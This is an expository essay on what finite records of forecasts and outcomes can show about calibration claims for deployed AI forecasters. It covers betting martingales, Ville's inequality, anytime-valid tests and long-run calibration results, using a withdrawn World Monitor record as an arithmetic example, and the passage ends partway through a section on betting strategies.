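# Which calibration claims about deployed AI forecasters can be verified from finite data

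## What a calibration claim says and how a record can bear on it

An AI forecaster is a system that gives a probability for an event before anyone knows the outcome, such as a 70% chance that a bill passes by June. Most current forecasters are general language models inside a program that makes them search the web, read the results and give a probability. A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

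Calibration matters to anyone who buys AI forecasts, because a single forecast is nearly impossible to check. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) asked a FutureSearch system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system answered 7%, after five minutes and at a cost of eight dollars. Nobody can score that answer for fourteen years, and even then one outcome will be little evidence of whether the right forecast was 7% or 20%. Today a buyer can instead examine the record, which is the finite list of forecasts made so far, with the outcomes known to date. Developers summarize such records in claims about calibration, and those claims differ a good deal in how far a record can support or undermine them.

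### One forecaster, four claims

World Monitor is an online service that publishes AI forecasts of political and economic events. Its founder, Elie Habib (2026), in *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, printed the system's record as it stood on July 22, 2026, with 32 scored forecasts. With Habib's percentages turned into numbers of events, it looks like this:

| Band of stated probabilities | Average in the band | Number of forecasts | Events expected if calibrated | Events that happened |
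|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 10% | 8% | 4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 10% to 20% | 11% | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 30% to 40% | 33% | 4 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 40% to 50% | 43% | 9 | 3.9 | 2 |
| 50% to 60% | 54% | 8 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 60% to 70% | 62% | 5 | 3.1 | 1 |

Habib called the low rows honest and the system overconfident between 40% and 70%. Take the two lowest rows, six forecasts in all. A developer looking at them might say any of the following:

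- Of the events the system has put below 20%, none has happened.
- Whenever the system gave 10%, the event really had a 10% chance, given what was known then.
- Over an endless run of questions, a tenth of the events it puts at 10% will happen.
- Its 10% forecasts next year will deserve the same trust.

The claim that no event given a probability below 20% has happened is about the finished record, so counting settles it if the record is right. World Monitor's record was wrong. In October 2026 Habib withdrew the figures because an audit had found outcomes entered without checking the data that decide them, forecasts counted more than once, and forecasts scored at a later probability than the one first published. The service had also voided 92 of the 124 resolved entries, mostly for vague criteria, leaving the 32 forecasts. The table is used below to illustrate the arithmetic, not as evidence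 about World Monitor.

Readers can also find smaller errors with simple arithmetic. Lightning Rod Labs' *Prediction Market Betting* reports a test on 251 live questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The company's Foresight-32B had an expected calibration error (roughly, the average gap between stated probability and frequency) of 6.0%, compared with 16.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The company describes its model's error as 69% lower, but these figures give a reduction of 63%. Elsewhere, the company uses 69% for the improvement over its own base model.

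The other three claims cover more than the record, and stating them requires some notation. We number the questions $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ and suppose for now that each outcome arrives before the next forecast. The forecast on question $t$ is $p_t$, and the outcome $y_t$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. We write $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ for everything known just before outcome $t$: the earlier forecasts and outcomes, the forecast $p_t$, and whatever the system had read. This information must not include $y_t$. Search results that leak later news break this condition, and Lightning Rod Labs' *Foresight 32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions* gives that risk as a reason for testing on live questions instead of old ones.

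As a property of the process that produces the outcomes, calibration means

$$P(y_t = 1 \mid p_t = v) = v \quad \text{for every value } v \text{ the forecaster uses.}$$

Conditional calibration is the stronger property that each forecast equals the event's probability given everything known at the time:

$$P(y_t = 1 \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}) = p_t \quad \text{for every } t.$$

A developer claims conditional calibration by saying that events forecast at 10% really had a 10% chance, given what was known. Nobody observes those chances, so a record of forecasts and outcomes can only be more or less improbable under the claim, which is enough for a statistical test.

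Long-run calibration means that, among the questions with forecast $v$, the share of events that happen tends to $v$ as the number of these questions grows without limit. Any finite record could be the start of a sequence that meets this condition or one that violates it, so a record can neither refute nor verify a claim of long-run calibration without a further assumption about how the sequence continues.

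A good record may not carry over to next year's forecasts, since both the system and the questions may change. In *AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), an interview with FutureSearch's chief executive Dan Schwarz, he discusses a set of stock rankings the company published in August 2025. Ten months later, the portfolio looked extremely good. Schwarz said this showed the method had been good ten months earlier, which is not what most people want to know. Habib likewise calls a good past score "evidence, not a promise".

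### Two calibrated forecasters

None of these claims is about accuracy. Suppose that 50 out of 100 events happen. Forecaster A gives 50% every time. Forecaster B gives 90% to 50 of the events, 45 of which happen, and 10% to the other 50, 5 of which happen. Both forecasters' probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly, but only B's forecasts help a user decide which events to prepare for.

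Statisticians call the difference sharpness. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) describe calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone, in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*. A forecaster should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, depends on both properties, and lower scores are better. A scores 0.25, and B scores $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.09$.

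Because of that mixture, a fairly good Brier score is weak evidence of calibration. World Monitor's printed score was 0.202, which Habib compared with the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 50% to everything. But only 5 of the 32 events in the table happened. A forecaster who knew that share in advance and gave 16% every time would have scored about 0.13 without telling users which events to expect.

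Forecaster A also shows that a forecaster can be calibrated without being conditionally calibrated. If the information B used was public, then each event had either a 90% or a 10% chance given that information. A's forecast of 50% was therefore wrong on every question, even though A is calibrated. An auditor who sees only A's forecasts and the outcomes cannot detect this.

A claim of calibration "given what was known" must specify whose knowledge is meant. *Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) does this by replacing $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ in the definition with the smaller body of information that a particular auditor has. It tests Chronos-2, a widely used time-series forecaster, on sales data from Rossmann stores. The forecasts are quantiles, numbers below which the outcome should fall with a stated probability. Audits that used only past hits and misses rarely rejected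 calibration at the middle quantiles, while audits that also used promotions and Saturdays found errors that the first group had missed. Calibration given more information implies calibration given less, so an auditor with limited information who refutes the weaker claim also refutes the stronger one. If that auditor finds no errors, the forecasts may still be miscalibrated given information the auditor lacks.

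### Refuting and certifying

An evaluator refutes a claim by rejecting it with a test that wrongly rejects a true claim with at most a stated probability $\alpha$, often 5%. To certify a claim, the evaluator instead tests and rejects the hypothesis that the forecaster's error is larger than some bound. The bound must be above zero, because a forecaster with a tiny error produces practically the same records as one with no error.

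Failing to refute a claim is different from both of these. None of the six events given low forecasts happened. If the stated probabilities were right and the outcomes independent, the probability of this would be $0.92^4 \times 0.89^2 \approx 0.57$, so the record gives no reason to reject them. But if each event had a 30% chance, all six would still fail to happen 12% of the time, and with a 39% chance, about 5% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the record is therefore also compatible with events more than four times as likely as the system stated. These six forecasts leave the system's low probabilities unrefuted, but that is not enough to call them "honest".

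The three rows between 40% and 70% contain 22 forecasts, whose stated probabilities add up to about 11 events, but only four happened. If the outcomes were independent and the probabilities correct, a count of four or fewer would occur less than one time in 500. A small record can therefore reveal a large calibration error, although the evidence here is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because someone chose this band after seeing the table.

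A record of hundreds of questions can still miss calibration errors, though only smaller ones than a shorter record would miss. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) gives a coin example that applies directly to a forecaster who gives 50% to every event. The best test with a fixed sample needs 280 outcomes to distinguish a true rate of 50% from one of 60%, with a 5% chance of error in either direction. If the true rate is 55%, the same test misses the error about half the time.

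### Looking more than once

So far the evaluator has fixed the number of questions in advance and tested once. Hardly anyone evaluates a running system that way. Outcomes arrive every day, and people follow the results on a dashboard.

Suppose an evaluator tests a forecaster's calibration at the 5% level on each week's new questions for fourteen weeks. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$, compared with 0.05 for a single test.

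More often the evaluator tests the whole record again after each outcome. These tests share data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly, but they do not stop. The usual measure is the p-value, which is the probability that a true hypothesis would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Ramdas and Wang point out that with most ordinary tests, someone who keeps collecting data until the p-value drops below 5% is certain to get there eventually, even if the hypothesis is true. The statistician Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey in which, despite this warning, 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

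Waiting until the end of a planned test period can also hide miscalibration. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, imagine a weather forecaster who updates a model and plans to test it after a year. Halfway through, she notices a strong bias. An ordinary test at that point is invalid because the data prompted it. If she waits out the year, the bias may reverse in the second half, and the full sample may look perfectly calibrated. Grob and colleagues found a similar problem in real inflation forecasts. Bayesian vector autoregressions, one family of models, were overconfident, and their worst failures came in distinct episodes, around the global financial crisis in the United States and the post-pandemic price surge in the euro area. Tests on the full sample often missed such failures.

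An evaluator could divide the 5% among a planned number of looks. For a system that stays in service, nobody knows that number.

### Betting against the forecaster

An alternative is to measure evidence with an e-value, a non-negative statistic $E$ whose expected value is at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true. Under that hypothesis, Markov's inequality gives $P(E \ge 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$, so an e-value of 20 is enough to reject at the 5% level. $E$ can be interpreted as the payout on a betting ticket that costs 1, which is a fair price if the hypothesis is true.

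A test martingale extends this to a sequence of bets. The gambler starts with wealth $M_0 = 1$ and reinvests everything at the forecaster's own odds:

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\,\bigl(1 + \lambda_t (y_t - p_t)\bigr).$$

The gambler picks $\lambda_t$ before seeing $y_t$, positive to bet on the event and negative to bet against it, and keeps it between $-1/(1-p_t)$ and $1/p_t$ so that the wealth never falls below zero. If conditional calibration holds, $y_t - p_t$ is zero on average given $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$, whatever the gambler chose. The expected wealth after the bet is then the wealth before it. No system of play can be expected to make money against a forecaster whose probabilities are right. (Antonov and colleagues place the same bet on whether the outcome falls below the forecast quantile.)

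In the following three-round example, the gambler suspects that the forecaster's probabilities are too high, and always bets half of the current wealth that the event will not happen.

In the first round the forecaster gives 60%, so a ticket that pays 1 if the event does not happen has a fair price of 0.40. The gambler keeps 0.50 and spends the other 0.50 on 1.25 tickets. The event does not happen, so the tickets pay 1.25 and the gambler has 1.75. If the event had happened, the gambler would have had only 0.50. The bet was fair at the stated odds, since $0.6 \times 0.50 + 0.4 \times 1.75 = 1$. The other rounds follow the same rule.

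| Round | $p_t$ | $\lambda_t$ | Factor if the event happens | Factor if not | Did it happen? | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −1.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 | no | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | yes | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | no | 2.19 |

A wealth of 2.19 is weak evidence, far below 20. How many more questions it takes to reach 20 depends on how wrong the forecaster is and how well the gambler bets.

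Staking half on "no" is equivalent to backing a rival forecaster who halves every stated probability. Each factor is the rival's probability for what happened divided by the forecaster's. The factors are 0.70/0.40, 0.25/0.50 and 0.625/0.25, in that order. Ramdas and colleagues show that every test martingale against a single distribution is a likelihood ratio of this sort, so choosing a bet also means choosing an alternative to test the forecaster against.

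The gambler has to choose the betting rule before the outcomes arrive. Applying the same halving rule to World Monitor's 32 forecasts, with the row averages in place of the individual probabilities, turns a starting capital of 1 into roughly 200. That would have been very strong evidence against the record as printed if the gambler had fixed the rule in advance, but it doesn't test the record if the gambler picked the rule after reading the table.

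### Ville's inequality

What makes the gambler's wealth suitable for a dashboard is a theorem that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If $M$ is a test martingale and the hypothesis is true, then

$$P(\text{there is some } t \text{ with } M_t \ge 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

Markov's inequality limits the chance that the wealth is 20 or more at one time fixed in advance, while Ville's inequality limits the chance that it reaches 20 or more at any time in the system's life.

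The proof takes a few lines. Let the gambler quit at the first moment $\tau$ when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, or at time $n$ if that comes sooner. Quitting is a decision that uses only what has already happened, and after it the wealth stands still, so the game stays fair and the expected final wealth is still 1. In the cases where the gambler reached the target by time $n$, the final wealth is at least $1/\alpha$. In all other cases it is at least zero. Hence

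$$1 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\, P(\tau \le n), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad P(\tau \le n) \le \alpha.$$

This holds for every $n$, so it holds for the whole infinite sequence. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) also presents the result as Markov's inequality applied at a stopping time, which is any rule for stopping that does not depend on the future.

An evaluator monitoring a forecaster can therefore check the wealth after every outcome and reject calibration as soon as it reaches 20. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) states that this rule has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever declaring a calibrated model miscalibrated, whenever and for whatever reason the monitoring stops. Methods with this guarantee are called anytime-valid. Ramdas and Wang prove that the guarantee still holds if a second evaluator takes over the wealth where the first one stopped, designs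 new bets using everything seen so far, and continues multiplying the wealth.

The proof also shows where the bound is loose. The wealth usually jumps past $1/\alpha$ instead of landing on it, and the inequality leaves out the money still held by gamblers who never reach the target. Over a finite horizon, the threshold of 20 is therefore stricter than necessary, though Ramdas and colleagues call the inequality "quite tight" in practice. Checking after every outcome doesn't have to require more data, either. In the coin example, the fixed test needs 280 outcomes, while a sequential test that stops as soon as the likelihood ratio reaches 20 or falls to 0.05 needs 139 on average when the true rate is 60%.

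The product of bets is fair only if each outcome is known before the next forecast, but a service that makes a one-year forecast every month has twelve questions open at once. Grob and colleagues, following Arnold and colleagues, describe a way around this. The evaluator splits the record into twelve interleaved parts, so that within each part every outcome is known before the next forecast, then bets on each part separately and averages the highest wealth that each has reached. To reject at 5%, this average has to reach $20 \times e \ln 12$, about 135. The threshold rises with the number of forecasts open at once, so the slow questions, which people most want answered, need the most evidence to test.

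### Many hypotheses at once

Some claims allow many distributions. For example, a developer may assert only that events of a certain type happen at a constant rate, without naming the rate, so there is no single set of odds to bet against. The evaluator can have one gambler bet against each possible rate, all on the same outcomes, and track the smallest wealth among them. If even that wealth grows large, it is evidence against every constant rate. The smallest wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, under every distribution the hypothesis allows. Ville's inequality holds for e-processes too. Ramdas and colleagues note that some hypotheses are so broad that a single gambler with full information can never make money against them. One is exchangeability, the hypothesis that the order of the outcomes carries no information,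 but an e-process can still grow against it.

The same crowd of gamblers yields estimates. Let $\theta$ be an unknown quantity, for instance the rate, assumed constant, at which events with a stated 10% happen. Send a gambler against each candidate value, and at each time $t$ let $C_t$ be the set of candidates whose gambler has not yet reached $1/\alpha$. The gambler who bets against the true value ever gets there with probability at most $\alpha$. So

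$$P(\theta \in C_t \text{ for every } t) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

A confidence sequence is a series of sets, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with a stated probability. The sets are commonly intervals that tend to narrow as outcomes come in. An ordinary confidence interval's guarantee holds only for one sample size chosen beforehand. Because a confidence sequence's guarantee covers every sample size, an evaluator who wants to certify that the true rate lies between 8% and 12% can check the interval every day and stop on the first day it fits entirely between those two numbers.

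## "It is calibrated in the long run"

A forecaster is calibrated in the long run if, as its forecasts near 10% accumulate, the share of those events that happen approaches the average of those forecasts. The same must hold near any other probability it keeps using.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine weather that alternates between rainy and dry days. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated in the long run, but an evaluator who looks only at the odd-numbered days, when it always rains, will see that the forecast is wrong.

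"Odd-numbered days" is an example of a checking rule, which is a rule for choosing the questions to examine that uses only what people know before each outcome. The choice may depend on the date, the subject, earlier outcomes or the forecast itself. It may not depend on the outcome, because an evaluator could then pick only the events that failed to happen and make any forecaster look bad. Let $s_t$ be 1 if the rule selects question $t$ and 0 if it does not, and let $n_t$ be the number of questions selected so far. The average gap on those questions is

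$$G_t = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} s_i\,(y_i - p_i).$$

A forecaster is calibrated in the long run with respect to a list of checking rules if $G_t \to 0$ for every rule on the list that selects infinitely many questions. Ordinary calibration uses only rules such as "select the forecasts between 9% and 11%".

Whether a forecaster passes a calibration test depends largely on the list of rules used to select questions. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, consider a forecaster who always gives 50% while the outcomes repeat 0, 0, 1, 1 forever. The event happens half the time overall, and also half the time on odd-numbered questions and on even-numbered ones. But after two zeros in a row the next outcome is always 1, so the forecaster fails if a rule selects only the questions that follow two zeros.

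The list cannot include every conceivable rule. A rule may depend only on a question's position in the sequence, and Bienvenu and Shen (2009) point out in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* that, for any given sequence, one such rule selects exactly the zeros. Theorists therefore limit the list to countably many rules, such as all those a computer program can carry out. Calibration of this kind can still be very demanding. Dawid (1985) proved in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* that any two sequences of forecasts based on the same information must agree in the limit if both meet his criterion.

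### A forecaster's certainty about itself

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the best-known argument that a forecaster will be calibrated in this sense. The argument applies to a coherent Bayesian, whose forecasts all come from a single probability distribution $\Pi$ over everything that might happen, updated as news arrives. Dawid proved that, for any checking rule, such a forecaster assigns probability one to the statement that $G_t \to 0$ if the rule selects infinitely many questions.

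The proof uses a martingale, though one that can go below zero, unlike a gambler's wealth. Divide each selected gap by the number of questions selected up to then, and add up the results:

$$U_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{s_i\,(y_i - p_i)}{n_i},$$

where terms with $s_i = 0$ count as zero. Under $\Pi$, each new term is zero on average given what the forecaster knows, so $U_t$ is a martingale. An outcome of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most ¼. Hence the expected value of $U_t^2$ never exceeds

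$$\frac14\left(1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \cdots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{24} \approx 0.41.$$

A martingale whose expected square stays below a fixed bound converges to a finite value with probability one. By Kronecker's lemma, if $U_t$ converges and $n_t$ grows without limit, then $G_t$, the plain average of the selected gaps, tends to zero.

The "probability one" in Dawid's result is the forecaster's own, so a forecaster can be certain of being calibrated and still be wrong. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, and so is certain of being calibrated, but Kadane expected the weather to contradict them within days.

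Dawid thought the result damaged the theory of coherence. Suppose 80% of daily temperatures turn out higher than the forecaster's medians, which should happen only half the time. A coherent forecaster must dismiss even this as chance, because adjusting later forecasts to correct the error would contradict the distribution $\Pi$ that produced them. Kadane was less troubled. He took the theorem to mean only that forecasters expect to learn, in the infinitely far future, all that anyone can learn about the next day's rain. Dawid added that the dilemma is harmless for a statistical system, because its users never thought it infallible and will change or discard it when its predictions conflict with reality. AI forecasters are systems of this kind, so their developers cannot cite the theorem as a reason to trust them.

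The theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that without this feedback, even a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated only under further conditions. Services with many questions open at once lack this feedback.

An evaluator can still use Dawid's proof by replacing $\Pi$ with the process that actually produces the outcomes. The proof then shows that a conditionally calibrated forecaster is also calibrated in the long run, with probability one under that process.

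### Outcomes that defeat any fixed program

No coherent forecasting program can be calibrated whatever happens. Dawid called it "doubtful, although not impossible" that one could exist, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none does. Suppose that whenever the program gives a probability of rain $x$ of up to 50%, the real probability is $x + 0.5$, and whenever $x$ is higher, the real probability is $1 - x$. Then it rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast, and on 10% of the days with a 90% forecast. No value of $x$ equals the corresponding real probability, so every forecast that recurs indefinitely is wrong.

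In the same year, Dawid gave a different proof that involves no chance. V'yugin's version, in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008), sets the outcome to 1 whenever the forecast is below 50% and to 0 otherwise. The average gap, outcome minus forecast, is therefore more than 0.5 for forecasts below 50% and −0.5 or lower for the rest. At least one of these groups is infinite, and its average gap never approaches zero.

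Take, for example, a forecaster who has seen $r$ events happen in $n$ questions and gives the next one the probability $(r+1)/(n+2)$, a classic way to estimate an unknown constant rate. Against Dawid's outcomes it does as follows:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 50% | 33% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 43% |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The pattern continues forever. The outcomes are easy to predict, and the forecaster is on the wrong side every time. Yet its forecasts approach 50% and half the events happen, so an evaluator who pools all forecasts between 45% and 55% will find nothing wrong. The evaluator can detect the failure only by separating forecasts just below 50% from those at exactly 50%.

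There are two known ways around the result. Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster that chooses its forecasts partly at random can guarantee calibration. Foster and Hart describe deterministic procedures that guarantee a weaker property, continuous calibration, which groups forecasts without sharp boundaries.

None of this is evidence that any actual system is miscalibrated, because the outcomes of elections and court cases are not chosen to contradict a forecast. But it does mean that a developer who promises long-run calibration from a deterministic forecaster is also making an assumption about the world.

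### Why every record fits

Long-run calibration is defined by a limit, so it depends only on what happens eventually. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to every question and the first 1,000 events all happen. If a tenth of the later events happen, the overall share falls to 10.09% after a million questions and tends to 10%. If instead exactly 100 of the first 1,000 events happen and every later event happens, the forecaster looks calibrated at first, but the share tends to 100%. As Kadane put it in his comment on Dawid, "no finite initial sequence constrains a limit in any way."

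Adding checking rules does not make long-run calibration verifiable from a finite record. If, after any such record, each later event happens with exactly the probability the forecaster states, then by Dawid's theorem the forecaster is calibrated, with probability one, on every rule in a countable list. But if the later outcomes follow Dawid's 1985 construction, a deterministic forecaster with the same record is miscalibrated.

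No statistical test can reliably confirm or reject long-run calibration from a finite record. If a test rejects it after some record, there is a process that is certain to produce that record and then keeps the forecaster calibrated from that point on. Under that process the test is always wrong, so its error rate can't be held to 5%. A test that certifies long-run calibration has the same problem, because some process is certain to produce the good record and then makes the forecaster miscalibrated. For a randomized forecaster of Foster and Vohra's type, long-run calibration is a mathematical property of the program and can be proved without the record.

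### Right frequencies, wrong probabilities

Even if an evaluator could see the whole infinite record and found $G_t \to 0$ for every rule on the list, they would not know that the probabilities were right. Jean Ville showed why in 1939 by answering Richard von Mises's 1919 proposal to define a random sequence by its frequencies. Under that definition, the share of heads must tend to a limit, and to the same limit on every subsequence that a rule selects without looking ahead. Ville gave a sequence that meets the definition but does not behave like coin tosses (*A Counterexample to Richard von Mises's Theory of Collectives*, translated by Glenn Shafer, 2005).

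The idea is easiest to see with the single rule "select each question that follows a 0". Outcomes that the rule selects go in one column and the rest go in another, with each column running 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Question 1 follows nothing, so it gets the first unselected entry, a 0. Question 2 follows a 0, so it gets the first selected entry, a 0. Question 3 also follows a 0, so it gets the next selected entry, a 1. Question 4 follows a 1, so it gets the next unselected entry, a 1. Continuing this way gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which is Foster and Vohra's sequence again.

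With more rules, each combination of rules that could select a question gets its own column, so ten rules need up to 1,024 columns. Every column alternates, starting with 0, so ones never outnumber zeros in any column or overall. Each column has at most one extra zero, so the frequency of ones tends to one half, both overall and among the questions each rule selects. To handle infinitely many rules, Ville introduced them one at a time, each late enough that its new columns could not disturb the frequencies.

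So the share of ones approaches 50% without ever exceeding it. With a fair coin, the chance that heads never take the lead in 10,000 tosses is about 0.8%, and in an endless series it is zero. The proofs in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville* (2018) also show that the outcomes each rule selects are too regular to have come from chance.

A gambler who bets at even odds can grow infinitely rich on such a sequence, in which the ones never outnumber the zeros. If the sequence repeats 0, 0, 1, 1, the counts are equal at the start and after every fourth outcome, and the next outcome is always a 0. A gambler who stakes everything on 0 at those moments doubles their wealth each time, turning 1 into 32 by the seventeenth outcome. Bienvenu and Shen describe a strategy for the general case. If the lead of zeros over ones keeps returning to some lowest value, then from some point on a 0 follows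 every return, and the gambler can stake everything on it. If the lead grows without limit, the gambler stakes the same small sum on 0 every time. Their wealth then rises with the lead and never falls below its starting value, because the lead is never negative. The gambler does not know in advance which case applies or what the lowest value is, but can split the starting money among countably many strategies, one for each possibility. The total grows without limit because one of those strategies does.

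An evaluator could add the rules "select when zeros lead by exactly $d$", for every $d$, to the list. Ville's theorem covers this longer list, but the lead can no longer keep returning to a lowest value, because the rule for that value would select almost only zeros. The lead must therefore grow without limit while shrinking as a share of all the outcomes. The frequency depends on that share, but a gambler who bets a fixed stake on zero every time wins in proportion to the lead. Ville could make the lead grow as slowly as he liked, so the gambler may have to wait a very long time to win much.

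A forecaster who gives 50% throughout this sequence is calibrated in the long run on every rule in the list. Yet a gambler betting at those odds grows infinitely rich, an event that has probability zero if each 50% forecast was correct. Ville therefore proposed replacing selection rules with martingales, which let the gambler choose how much to stake on each outcome as well as when to bet. The betting test of conditional calibration is based on this idea.

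### Attaching a rate

A developer can make the long-run claim testable by adding how fast the gap must close. The claim then has the form

$$|G_t| \le b(t) \quad \text{for every } t,$$

with a stated function $b$ that falls to zero. A single violation refutes it by simple counting. If the bound holds forever, then $G_t \to 0$, so the new claim implies the old one for the rule in question.

A claim of long-run calibration has to state its constants before it can be checked against a finite record. Foster and Vohra's bound for forecasters with guaranteed calibration says that the expected total error over $T$ questions grows no faster than a multiple of $T^{2/3}$, so the average error shrinks like a multiple of $T^{-1/3}$. If that multiple is unspecified, the claim is compatible with any finite record. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) examines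 how far the exponent in the total error can fall. Vovk (2005), in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, complained that almost all known calibration results were asymptotic and set out to replace them with explicit inequalities.

The bound must not be too tight either. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) gives the example of a margin of 0.1 after one question. A forecaster who truthfully gives 80% fails it whether or not the event happens. Even a bound that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$ is eventually too tight. As Ville noted, the gap between the observed frequency and the true probability in a series of independent tosses exceeds any fixed multiple of $1/\sqrt{t}$ infinitely often.

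A bound that shrinks only slightly more slowly is enough. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give one that becomes, for outcomes of 0 or 1,

$$b(t) = 0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2t) + 0.72\,\ln(10.4/\alpha)}{t}}.$$

Under conditional calibration, the average gap over all questions stays within $b(t)$ at every time at once, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The events need not be independent or have equal probabilities. For $\alpha = 5\%$ the bound compares as follows with the usual margin for one test at a time fixed in advance, for forecasts of 50%:

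| Number of questions | Margin for one planned test | Bound for all times at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.098 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.065 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.021 |

Being able to check the data at any time thus makes the margin about twice as wide. Howard and colleagues recommend this formula only when simplicity matters, and describe others that keep the ratio below two.

On small records, the bound can detect only large gaps. The withdrawn World Monitor table, used again only for its arithmetic, has 32 forecasts, with about 13 expected events and 5 that happened. That is an average gap of 0.25, which is within the bound of 0.34 for 32 forecasts. The same gap would exceed the bound after about 60 forecasts.

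A violation refutes the developer's stated rate and is evidence against conditional calibration at the 5% level. It doesn't count against the claim that the gap will eventually close. A developer who responds that convergence is just slower than expected is again making a claim that no record can test, unless they also state a new rate.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an overall average, so an evaluator will want to apply the bound to checking rules as well, with $n_t$ in place of $t$. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%, the evaluator has to divide it among the rules. With a hundred rules at 0.05% each, the bound after 1,000 selected questions rises only from 0.065 to 0.081. The list of rules can even be infinite if the first rule gets 2.5% and each later rule gets half as much as the one before it. The tenth rule then has a bound of 0.089 after 1,000 selected questions.

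## "Each probability was right, given what was known"

This claim is called conditional calibration, and the betting test checks it directly. If the claim is true, the gambler's wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If it is false, the result depends on the bets, and a gambler who chooses them badly can go broke even when every probability is wrong.

### From a stake to a rival forecast

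Each question multiplies the gambler's wealth by $1+\lambda_t(y_t-p_t)$, and the limits on $\lambda_t$ keep this factor from falling below zero. For a forecast of 80%, the limits are −5 and 1.25. At either limit the gambler stakes everything, so one wrong guess reduces their wealth to zero and ends the test.

Staking half on "no" amounted to backing a rival who halves every forecast. For any other stake, the rival's probability is

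$$q_t = p_t + \lambda_t\,p_t(1-p_t).$$

The wealth is then multiplied by $q_t/p_t$ if the event happens and by $(1-q_t)/(1-p_t)$ if it does not. The limits on $\lambda_t$ correspond to rivals who give 0% and 100%.

Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add up, and the average logarithm determines how fast the wealth grows. If the event's real chance is $\pi$, the expected log growth on one question is

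$$g = \pi \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-\pi)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

It is largest when $q=\pi$, so the best bet is simply the truth.

Suppose the forecaster gives 80% to events that happen 70% of the time, and the gambler bets on 70%. The stake is $\lambda=-0.625$, so a "yes" multiplies the gambler's wealth by $0.7/0.8=0.875$ and a "no" multiplies it by $0.3/0.2=1.5$. The expected log growth per question is $0.7\ln 0.875+0.3\ln 1.5\approx 0.028$. For wealth to grow 20-fold, total log growth must reach $\ln 20\approx 3.0$, which takes about 106 questions. If the true rate is 75% and the gambler bets on 75%, growth per question drops to 0.0074 and the gambler needs about 406 questions.

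Individual runs vary considerably around these figures. In the 70% case, a standard approximation for random walks gives the gambler about a one in four chance of reaching 20 within 50 questions and roughly a one in ten chance of needing more than 212.

For small errors the growth is close to $(\pi-p)^2/(2p(1-p))$, so halving the error roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. Errors of the same size are easier to find near 0% and 100%. Detecting that a forecast is ten points too high takes about 149 questions if the forecast is 50%, but only 43 if it is 95%.

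### When nobody knows the right bet

In practice the gambler does not know the true rate. The table below compares three gamblers who all face forecasts of 80%. One happens to back the true rate, one always backs 70%, and one learns from the record, backing $(r+1)/(n+2)$ after $r$ events in $n$ questions. Each entry is the number of questions a gambler needs to reach a wealth of 20 if the share of events matches the true rate exactly.

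| True rate | Backs the true rate | Always backs 70% | Learns from the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 70% | 106 | 106 | 195 |
| 75% | 406 | 2,460 | 850 |
| 78% | 2,450 | loses money | 6,000 |

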